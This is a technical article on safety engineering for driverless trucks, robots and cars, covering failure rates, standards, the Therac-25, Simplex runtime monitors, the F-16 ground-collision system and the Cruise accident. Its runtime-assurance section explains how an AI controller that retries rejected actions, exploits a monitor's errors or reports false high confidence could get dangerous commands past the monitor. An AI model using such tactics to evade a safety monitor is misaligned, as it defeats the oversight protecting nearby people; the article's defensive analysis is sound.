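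Giving the floor more grip would shorten the 4.66-metre field more than speeding up the electronics would. Halving the response time to 0.15 seconds would shorten it by 0.47 metres. A floor coating that grips as well when wet as dry concrete does would let the truck slow twice as quickly, shortening the field by 1.77 metres to 2.89 metres, provided that the load stays on the forks under the harder braking.

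### Failure rates and proof tests

The PFH of the stopping function is the sum of its parts' dangerous failure rates. We assume 8 dangerous failures per 100 million hours for the scanner, 1 for the safety controller and 2 for the STO function in the drive. The total is 11, or a PFH of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. This falls within PL d (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶), even though each part's rate alone is low enough for PL e.

The sum also leaves out the brakes, which the truck needs to stop. If they add 20 dangerous failures per 100 million hours, the PFH rises to 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. That is still PL d, but the stopping function would fail somewhere in the fleet about once every 16 years instead of once every 45.

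Safety laser scanners are generally certified to PL d at most, even if their electronics rarely fail. In an aisle so narrow that the risk graph requires PL e, the company could not rely on such a scanner alone and would have to widen the aisle or keep people out.

The edge sensor at the loading dock may go years without a demand, so its PFD depends on the interval between tests, T. Suppose it develops a hidden dangerous failure once every 50 years on average, so λ is 0.02 per year. The formula PFD = λT/2 gives the following results for a planner that heads for the edge once every five years.

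| Time between tests | PFD | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.05 | one in 100 years |
| 1 year | 0.01 | one in 500 years |
| 6 months | 0.005 | one in 1,000 years |
| 1 month | 0.0008 | one in 6,000 years |

The company accepts one fall in a thousand years, so it has to test the sensor every six months. That interval is short enough only if the test finds every dangerous failure. A technician who presses a test button without driving the truck to the edge might miss one failure in ten, such as a sensor that has slipped out of position. Failures of that kind stay hidden until someone replaces the sensor, say after 20 years. They add 0.1 × 0.02 × 20 / 2 = 0.02 to the PFD, four times the permitted total. Testing every month would hardly help, because each test would miss the same failures.

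### What the standards require of robots and trucks

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the installation around it. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, Part 2 requires performance level (PL) d by default for a protective stop, which is triggered by a device such as a scanner or light curtain. An emergency stop needs only the lower PL c, which fits its role as a supplement to other protective measures.

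Part 2 also requires a reduced-speed function at PL d, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. Under certain conditions, it requires an enabling function at PL d too. Technicians usually control this with a switch that they must keep half pressed, so that letting go or gripping it hard in alarm stops the robot. At 250 millimetres per second, the arm moves about 12 centimetres if the technician takes half a second to react, so a person nearby has a fair chance of getting out of the way.

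The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reports that Part 1 now divides robots into two classes for functional safety, specifies a test for the maximum force a Class I robot can exert, and includes cybersecurity requirements. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20, so every robot manufacturer has gaps to close. An older robot may lack functions that a buyer now expects, even if it met the standard when it was built.

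The standard for driverless trucks is ISO 3691-4:2023. According to ANSI's summary, the brakes must work when the power supply fails and act automatically when the truck loses control of its speed or steering. They must also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, which the manufacturer must specify, accounting for factors such as speed and friction. A truck that meets this requirement on dry concrete may fail it on a wet floor. The standard does not cover trucks driven by remote control.

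BSI, the British standards body, notes that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects a driverless truck's safety, and that an annex to ISO 3691-4 specifies how to prepare the zone. The buyer owns the floor and the racks, so even the supplier of a good truck cannot guarantee safety alone.

Safety certificates do not transfer easily between kinds of machine. A3's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, written by engineers at a safety consultancy, notes that a laser sensor designed for machines moving at up to 2 metres per second would not suit a car moving at 67 metres per second. It adds that there is no fixed conversion between the safety ratings used for cars (ASIL) and for machines (PL). A company that wants to put a certified car sensor on its trucks has to assess it again.

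### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about a hundred times as strong as electron treatment did. The beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-rays, or moved in magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could burn through the patient.

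An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. The machine could work without its computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied on software checks instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

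A typical single dose is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; the patient died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, surgery, minor disability |
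| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; the patient died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 in AECL's later test | The patient died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | The patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April |

In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The program was setting magnets during that time, and because of an error it checked for changes only at the beginning. Another part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable into position for electrons, but the beam was still set for X-rays.

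The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54". It displayed a dose far below the prescribed one because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. In the March accident the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did, and the patient received a second dose. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could neither see nor hear him.

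AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, and new users were too slow to trigger it.

A different fault occurred at Yakima in 1987, involving a variable that controlled whether the program checked the turntable. The program kept adding 1 to this variable while it waited for the operator, and it skipped the check whenever the value was zero. The variable could hold nothing above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, and the beam came on without the check, while the turntable was in a position meant only for using a lamp to line up the patient.

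AECL had good reason to add an independent device earlier. After the Hamilton overdose, it blamed a small switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate turntable sensor in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL agreed only after the sixth overdose. Its final plan included that sensor, interlocks for the turntable, and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does.

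The strongest evidence for hardware interlocks comes from a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago. Whenever a new class of students began to use it, fuses blew and breakers tripped, up to three times a week. Physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same software fault as in the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was in danger.

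The same software fault killed patients on the Therac-25 and blew fuses on the Therac-20, which is close to a controlled experiment. The comparison shows that independent hardware can make a software fault harmless, but not that every kind of hardware would. The Therac-20's circuits worked because someone had recognised an unspread beam as a hazard and built a device to guard against it. The Therac-25 also had hardware, including the switches on its turntable, but it only sent signals to the software, which controlled the machine's response.

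Leveson and Turner could not establish which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses. They also reject the idea of a single cause, and list AECL's poor follow-up of accident reports and its unrealistic risk estimates as contributing factors along with the missing interlocks. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that nearly all accidents involving software result from flawed requirements, whereas the two known faults in this machine were coding errors. An interlock built to the same flawed requirement as the software would fail with it. She also reports that engineers still often replace hardware backups with software, including in aircraft and nuclear plants, or put the backups under software control.

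### Blind spots, needless stops and wear

The Therac-25's operators had learned to ignore its warnings. One radiation therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all harmless, and operators could resume treatment by pressing a single key. People can similarly learn to ignore the truck's scanner if dust causes it to stop the truck.

The company could reduce these stops by having the scanner wait for eight successive sweeps instead of two, because dust rarely stays in one place for long. At an assumed 0.04 seconds per sweep, this adds 0.24 seconds to the response. The truck and a person walking towards it come 0.74 metres closer in that time, so the field has to be that much longer and will catch more harmless objects. Cleaning the floor would reduce the stops without lengthening the field.

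The scanner also has blind spots. It scans a plane perhaps 20 centimetres above the floor, so it detects people by their legs. It can miss a worker who leans out from a rack with their feet behind an upright, or one lying below the plane. It cannot detect that the floor ends, so the loading dock needs its own sensor. Polished metal may reflect the light away from the scanner. A forward-facing scanner gives no protection when the truck reverses or its rear swings out in a turn. Designers have to cover these cases with more scanners, lower speeds or barriers.

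Wear can make the stopping function inadequate without any part failing completely. If worn brakes slow the truck by only 0.7 metres per second every second, it needs 2.06 metres to stop from full speed, which is more than the 1.78 metres calculated for a person standing still. Nobody may notice, because the truck still stops every time. The safety controller can measure each stopping distance with the wheel sensor and take the truck out of service when the distance grows.

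Frequent stops also wear out the switching parts. A truck that stops ten times an hour for 4,000 hours a year makes 40,000 stops. If one in ten brake relays of the type it uses fails dangerously within 400,000 operations, the company should replace the truck's relays after ten years at the latest. A new planner that triggers the scanner twice as often would cut that to five years.

### Bypassing by workers

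PFH calculations do not account for people disabling safeguards, for example by putting tape over a scanner. It is hard to measure how often this happens because few people admit to it, and the best figures come from surveys of safety specialists in Germany.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined a short questionnaire for about a thousand specialists with a detailed study of some 200 machines. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports the results for metalworking companies. On average, the specialists estimated that workers had permanently bypassed 14% of protective devices and temporarily bypassed another 23%. In cases that inspectors examined on site, operators rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did. A statement from the accident insurers on DGUV's website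 applies the 37% total to machines instead of devices, which is a different claim because one machine can have several devices.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) gives the results of a newer survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022. It reached 839 people, most of them safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents estimated that safeguards were permanently disabled on 10% of machines and temporarily disabled on 17.2%.

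The two surveys' figures for bypassing, 37% and then 27%, are not directly comparable because the first survey counted devices in metalworking and the second counted machines in all industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the newer estimate is 39.6%, which gives no sign of improvement, although 57% of the respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the past decade. Both surveys rest on estimates, and the respondents to the second chose to take part, so people who had seen bypassing may have been more likely to answer.

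EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item about the same survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassing. That number cannot have come from the survey alone, because respondents were asked only whether an accident or near accident had ever occurred. About a quarter of them knew of an accident.

The reasons for bypassing safeguards are clearer than how often it happens. Troubleshooting was named by 63% of respondents as one of the tasks for which people most often disable safeguards, and about half named setting up and repair. These tasks often require workers to watch the machine move from close by. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) also attributes much of the problem to machines that have no safe way to do such work, and notes that recent models have the problem too. Some superiors and manufacturers share responsibility. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was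 aware of the bypass, and a fifth had seen the manufacturer's own staff disable safeguards.

Forty-five percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said the same about devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. This is a reason to choose a light barrier over a door where both would protect people equally well.

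For the truck, the most useful measure is probably a maintenance mode enforced by the safety controller. A technician pulling plastic wrap out of a wheel could then turn the wheels slowly while holding an enabling switch, without taping over the scanner. The controller can also detect some bypasses. The scanner's readings should change as the truck moves, so if they stay the same for several metres, the controller can stop the truck until someone has checked the scanner.

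## Monitors and fallbacks for machines that cannot simply be switched off

Every device on the truck protects people by cutting the drive power and applying the brakes. That works because a truck standing on a level floor cannot run into anyone. Some other machines are still dangerous when switched off. An aircraft that loses power in flight still has to come down. A car that loses its motor in the fast lane of a motorway coasts to a halt in front of traffic that may not stop in time.

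A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a robot that weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.7 metres tall loses motor power and topples like a rigid pole, it releases about 580 joules, and its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. It could land on anyone within 1.7 metres, including the person who pressed the emergency stop.

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it responds to a fault by shutting down, and fail-operational if it keeps working. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) applies this distinction to cars. Driver-assistance systems can be fail-safe because a human driver is still in charge, but a system that both drives and watches the road has to be fail-operational. If its AI controller makes a dangerous mistake, the car may still have to travel a few hundred metres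 to stop safely on the hard shoulder, and something other than that controller should steer it there.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other researchers developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running plant. It has four parts, which work through the same cycle many times a second:

1. The AI controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as "accelerate at 1 metre per second squared".
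2. The fallback controller works out its own command for the same moment, such as "brake fully".
3. The runtime monitor predicts where the AI controller's command would take the machine, and checks whether the fallback controller could still bring it to safety from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes on the AI controller's command. If not, the switch passes on the fallback controller's command.

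The builder has to verify the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch, but not the AI controller. This is practical because the fallback controller doesn't have to do the machine's job. A delivery van's fallback may only be able to brake in a straight line. The truck's scanner and spring brakes are a Simplex arrangement with about the simplest fallback possible.

The F-16 fighter's protection against flying into the ground works the same way, with a human pilot in place of the AI controller. It is the main example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its academic partners. The tutorial also advises leaving such a system out if a simple controller can do the job or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because a monitor then only adds cost, parts that can fail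 and ways for an attacker to get in.

### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor needs an exact test for when it is too late to keep the machine safe, because a machine can meet every safety requirement now and still be unable to avoid violating one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time.

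The monitor therefore works with a smaller set, the recoverable states. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can bring the machine from that state to a safe one and keep it there, without violating the safety requirement on the way. This set depends on both the fallback and the machine. For example, a fallback that can steer a car around an obstacle can prevent a collision in some situations where braking alone would be too late.

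Let x be the machine's present state, u the command from the AI controller, and F(x, u) the predicted state at the next moment when the fallback could take over. The switching rule is then:

- If F(x, u) is recoverable, carry out u.
- Otherwise, hand control to the fallback now.

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it always remains in one, because a command from the AI controller goes through only if it leads to another recoverable state, and the fallback by definition keeps the machine recoverable. This holds however the AI controller works, as long as the prediction F is right.

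Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a standing obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop once the brakes act, by the same formula as for the truck. We assume that the switch takes 0.3 seconds to take effect, during which the car covers 6 metres. The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is 39.3 metres away.

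That is correct only if the car holds its speed during the 0.3 seconds. The AI controller is still in control until the brakes act, and it may be accelerating as hard as the car can. If that is 3 metres per second squared, the car covers 6.1 metres in that time, reaches 20.9 metres per second and then needs 36.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at 42.5 metres.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
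|---|---|
| Steady speed until the brakes act | 39.3 m |
| The AI controller accelerates until the brakes act | 42.5 m |
| The same, with a monitor that checks only every 0.1 s | 45.7 m |
| The AI controller accelerates, and a wet road halves the braking | 78.9 m |

The third row is longer because the monitor has to act on any danger that would arise before its next check. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) accordingly defines the switching condition as an exit from the safe region that would occur within the next update period.

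The wet road is the most important case. If the monitor is set for dry asphalt and switches at 42.5 metres, but the road is wet, the car may still be moving at nearly 15 metres per second when it hits the obstacle, even though every part of the system worked as intended. To avoid this, the company can either set the monitor to use the wet-road figure all the time, which makes the car brake much earlier than necessary on dry days, or keep the car off wet roads.

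The monitor has to measure the speed of other traffic as well as its distance, because the safe gap depends on that speed. If the obstacle is a car also travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake no harder than 6 metres per second squared, a gap of 9.2 metres is enough, instead of 42.5 metres.

For the car, one line of algebra describes the recoverable states, but most machines are too complex for such a formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that needs less mathematics beforehand but more computing on board. In every cycle, the monitor simulates the fallback's manoeuvre from the predicted state. It accepts the AI controller's command if the simulated machine stays within the allowed states and ends in a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe. For a ground vehicle, this means being stopped in a safe place. An aeroplane cannot stop, but it can circle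 over clear ground, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that never crosses another craft's path.

The prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. The simulation also checks the requirement only at a series of moments, so in principle the machine could violate it between two of them.

With this method, the program that proposes escape manoeuvres doesn't have to be trustworthy, and can even be a neural network, because the monitor checks each proposal before the machine relies on it. If the program finds no acceptable manoeuvre in some cycle, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. The monitor and the program that steers the machine along the stored path must be trustworthy instead.

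### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching from full acceleration to full braking is hard on passengers and brakes. A gentler method starts earlier and changes the AI controller's command only as much as safety requires.

It needs a function h(x) that measures the safety margin. This function is positive or zero in recoverable states and negative in all others. For the car, with distance d to the obstacle and speed v, it is the distance left over after a full stop, h = d − v²/12. In each cycle, the filter chooses the command u that is closest to the AI controller's command and satisfies

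dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Engineers call h a control barrier function if some possible command always satisfies the inequality. The margin may shrink, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The machine therefore never crosses into the states where h is negative.

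For the car, let α(h) = kh, where k is a constant that the designer chooses. If a is the car's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −v − va/6. The inequality then becomes a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ −6 + 6kh/v.

With k set to 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limit works out as follows.

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
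| 63.3 m | 30 m | +3 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the AI controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the filter does not change the command until the obstacle is 63.3 metres away. It then reduces the acceleration, brakes gently, and brakes fully only if the margin runs out. Full braking satisfies the inequality at every distance, so an acceptable command always exists. These distances do not include the 0.3-second delay, which adds 6 metres to each if the car holds its speed during it.

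The designer can tune the behaviour with k. If k is 3 per second, the filter does nothing until the obstacle is 43.3 metres away, and then has to act much more abruptly.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle heading for a wall, and both prevented a collision. The filter changed its commands smoothly and kept the vehicle slightly farther from the limit than the switch did. As a practical example, they describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can upload code to drive a group of small robots. The operators cannot check every program, so a barrier-function filter keeps the robots from hitting each other and otherwise leaves the users' commands unchanged.

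The Robotarium's robots move slowly on a flat floor, under cameras that track each one, but a suitable h is much harder to find for a complicated machine. The filter also has to solve a small optimisation problem every cycle, using a program that someone has to verify. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback controller for when the filter finds no solution. To allow for wind, slopes or worn tyres, designers can require the inequality to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size, but the guarantee does not cover larger ones.

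### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The best-documented system of this kind in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced in autumn 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover at that moment, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path, with a safety buffer added, would meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

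In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

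Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, has since credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. The company has an interest in reporting a high number, but the count is easier to verify than most such claims because flight recorders show whether an unconscious pilot was heading for the ground.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions only third. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It must not act on faulty data, since a failed navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

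Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the pilots' acceptance of the system. In a psychological study, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A system that intervenes too readily would then protect nobody, like the warehouse scanner that was covered with tape.

To avoid needless recoveries, the designers had to define which recoveries were needless. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and pulled up at the last moment that still felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the aircraft can delay its pull-up by no more than 1.5 seconds before it would scrape the ground, an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, so an automatic recovery does not interfere with the pilot.

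The acceptable balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on the machine. Lift doors can reopen needlessly without hurting anyone, so their designers can make the sensor very sensitive. A car that brakes needlessly on a motorway may cause a collision.

The F-16's record is strong evidence that a monitor with one simple, well-tested manoeuvre can save lives in daily use. It is weaker evidence about AI controllers, because the pilot is a trained human who rarely needs rescuing. Mountains are also an unusually easy hazard to monitor. They don't move, and a map shows where they are before take-off, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise anything.

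### Switching back

The system needs a rule for ending the fallback's control once the danger has passed. If the monitor returns control as soon as a single check succeeds, the AI controller may repeat the command that caused the problem. The fallback then takes over again, and the machine jerks as control switches back and forth. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin for switching back than for switching over. For example, a car might have to gain 10 metres of margin and keep it for two seconds before the AI controller regains control.

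A time limit or a larger margin suits brief dangers, such as a dive that the aircraft has pulled out of. But a fault in the AI controller itself will still be there two seconds later, so a person should find out what happened before the AI controller gets control back.

Aniculaesei and colleagues built such a system for a self-driving delivery van. It calculates a zone around the van from its speed, steering angle and braking path, and uses laser sensors to check whether anything is inside. It also checks that the camera image is sharp enough. If either check fails, the van brakes to a stop, and only a safety driver, who may be in a remote control centre, can release the brake. The driver then chooses one of four modes: fully automatic driving, automatic driving at reduced speed with a smaller zone, remote driving, or driving from inside the van.

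The team tested the system on a model car and on a full-size vehicle at a test track. The braking, which they call a fail-operational reaction, is an emergency stop. This is acceptable for a slow van but would often be dangerous on a motorway. They also left out a second monitor that their earlier design had included to detect untested situations.

Releasing the brake remotely brings back the problem of the supervisor who sees an empty aisle on the screen. The person who restarts the machine needs to see anywhere somebody could be trapped.

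Machines with several controllers have a further difficulty, because one fallback may depend on another. Phan and colleagues describe a small rover whose mission planner sends it back to the last charging station when the battery runs low. The planner's monitor has to account for the energy the return trip will take, but only the fallback version of the navigation program guarantees that the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out. If the planner switches to its fallback and navigation doesn't, the rover may run out of power on the way. Phan and colleagues therefore make the two switch together, and prove that under this rule the rover neither runs out of power nor hits a stationary obstacle.

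Two fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace may be unable to avoid both with the standard manoeuvres. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that the aircraft may cross the boundary. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a system costs far more and takes longer to build.

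### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the light when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked, but it was still travelling at nearly 19 miles per hour (about 8 metres per second) when it struck her. It ran over her and stopped.

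The car then moved off again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging the woman beneath it about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped for good only after its software treated irregular wheel speeds as a fault. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's data. Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, explains why the car moved again. The software had lost track of the woman after the other car hit her, and it misclassified the car's collision with her as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. One of the cameras showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not identify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human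 driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for many situations, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had complained that driverless taxis got in its way. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or close beside it. The perception software had lost track of the woman, and the same error led the car to choose the fallback that dragged her. In terms of the switching rule, the car was not in a state from which that fallback could reach safety, and nothing independent of the perception software checked whether it was.

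The car was already in a better state when it first stopped, because standing still did not add to her injuries. The mistake was to move again without positive evidence that moving was safe. After a collision, the car should stay where it is unless somebody has checked around and beneath it. The truck's specification has such a rule for jams. Under this rule, a taxi will sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump until help arrives.

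In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing could easily have missed a problem that rare. Hazard analysts could have found it by checking when each fallback would itself cause harm, as they do for each command in STPA.

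California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators the day after the accident. Cruise's representatives played a video of the accident but did not point out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

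### Replacing the AI controller without a new safety argument

Because the truck has a separate scanner, the company can retrain the planner without a new safety argument. The same can be true of a machine with a monitor and a fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) shows when this is true. The paper is a draft and purely mathematical, but it identifies a mistake that is easy to make.

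Suppose a monitor tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous ones. Many AI controllers propose another action when the monitor rejects one, and keep trying until something passes. If all the proposals are dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises from 5% for one attempt to 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. Repeated attempts raise the risk in this way even if the controller is not malicious.

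To address this, Wan and colleagues have the monitor work out the complete set of permitted actions before it examines any proposal. They prove that the probability of this set containing at least one dangerous action equals the risk from the worst possible AI controller, including one that can identify and exploit the monitor's errors. Trying again doesn't help such a controller, because a rejected action remains outside the set.

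For a whole period of operation, they bound the probability of a safety violation by

Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the monitor's estimated range. Σε is the sum, over all cycles, of the probability that the monitor computes the permitted set incorrectly. It is zero if the calculation is deterministic and correct, which is a good reason not to use a learned or random test there. η is the risk that remains in the proof of the fallback and of the machine's physics.

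The bound holds for any AI controller, even if the company replaces it while the machine is running, provided that two conditions are met. Every command to the motors or brakes must pass through the monitor, and the AI controller must not weaken the permitted set. The controller may suggest removing permitted actions, but the bound no longer holds if a rule relaxes the check when the controller reports high confidence, because a bad controller can report high confidence every time.

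Γ also needs care. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities, each with an independent 95% confidence interval, the chance that all 13 intervals are right is only 51%.

The demand rate still matters despite this result. As with the storage tank, a new controller that calls on the fallback more often makes accidents from fallback hardware failures more likely. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring η to hold for the worst possible controller. A company that calculates η from its current controller's record still has to repeat that part of the argument after every update.

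Their second theorem concerns sensors that cannot fully distinguish two situations. Suppose driving on is safe if the object ahead is a plastic bag and dangerous if it is a child. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits driving on when it is a child, and β the chance that it forbids driving on when it is a bag. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Then for any monitor whatever,

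α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.1 and the company wants the monitor to stop for no more than 5% of bags, the monitor will permit driving on in at least 85% of the cases with a child. No monitor that relies on the same readings can do better. The company can buy better sensors, keep bags and children off the route, choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down, or hand over to the fallback.

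### Robots run by foundation models

Robot makers have begun using foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of text, images or robot movements, to interpret scenes and plan actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for such machines. The agenda came from an expert seminar, and its fourteen authors come from universities and the self-driving software company TIER IV.

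They do not expect anyone to verify a general-purpose model soon, and propose separating its capabilities from its permissions. The model can suggest plans of any complexity, but it may control the motors only while a Simplex monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. For a small violation, the monitor blocks or changes a single action. If the assumptions behind the whole plan no longer hold, for instance because the perception system reports too much uncertainty, a verified safe controller takes over.

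To make such checks possible, Zheng and colleagues want the perception system to output an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, each with its uncertainty. A monitor can check a statement such as "the person is 1.2 metres from the arm", but not the millions of numbers inside a network. Zheng and colleagues also insist that a threshold derived from testing is a finding about the tests and is not a guarantee.

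They name four unsolved problems:

- Requirements such as "keep a safe distance" have to become conditions that a program can check, without losing exceptions that people take for granted.
- The list of objects has to match the physical world.
- Evidence about separate parts has to add up to a claim about the whole machine.
- The safety argument has to stay valid as the model and the surroundings change.

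Zheng and colleagues suggest starting with tasks where a separate program can check the model's output completely, then combining these parts into larger systems, and only later seeking certification for robots that act on their own. The order is sensible, but they report no experiment showing that the complete scheme works. The most serious of the four problems is probably the match with the physical world. If the list omits a person, as happened with the Cruise car's software, the robot can hit them even when every later check is correct.

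### Standards for legged robots

Existing machine standards fit legged robots poorly. A robot arm bolted to the floor and a driverless truck both stay upright without power, so their standards can rely on cutting the power. Since 2025, ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. These robots, whether legged or wheeled, fall over unless they keep balancing.

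Its hardest task is to define what an emergency stop should do. The robot could crouch or sit down under control, and cut its motor power only once it is resting on the floor. This resembles the controlled stop of a motor drive, but the robot has to keep its balance all the way down, possibly on a slippery floor while holding a box. The balancing program therefore becomes part of the safety function and has to meet the performance level required for that function.

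Many legged robots balance with a learned program. If the same program also carries out the emergency stop, the robot has no independent fallback. A simpler verified controller for crouching would provide one, but it would have to work from every posture the learned program might leave the robot in. It might be able to recover the robot from only a small part of its normal movements, and the monitor would then have to forbid the rest.

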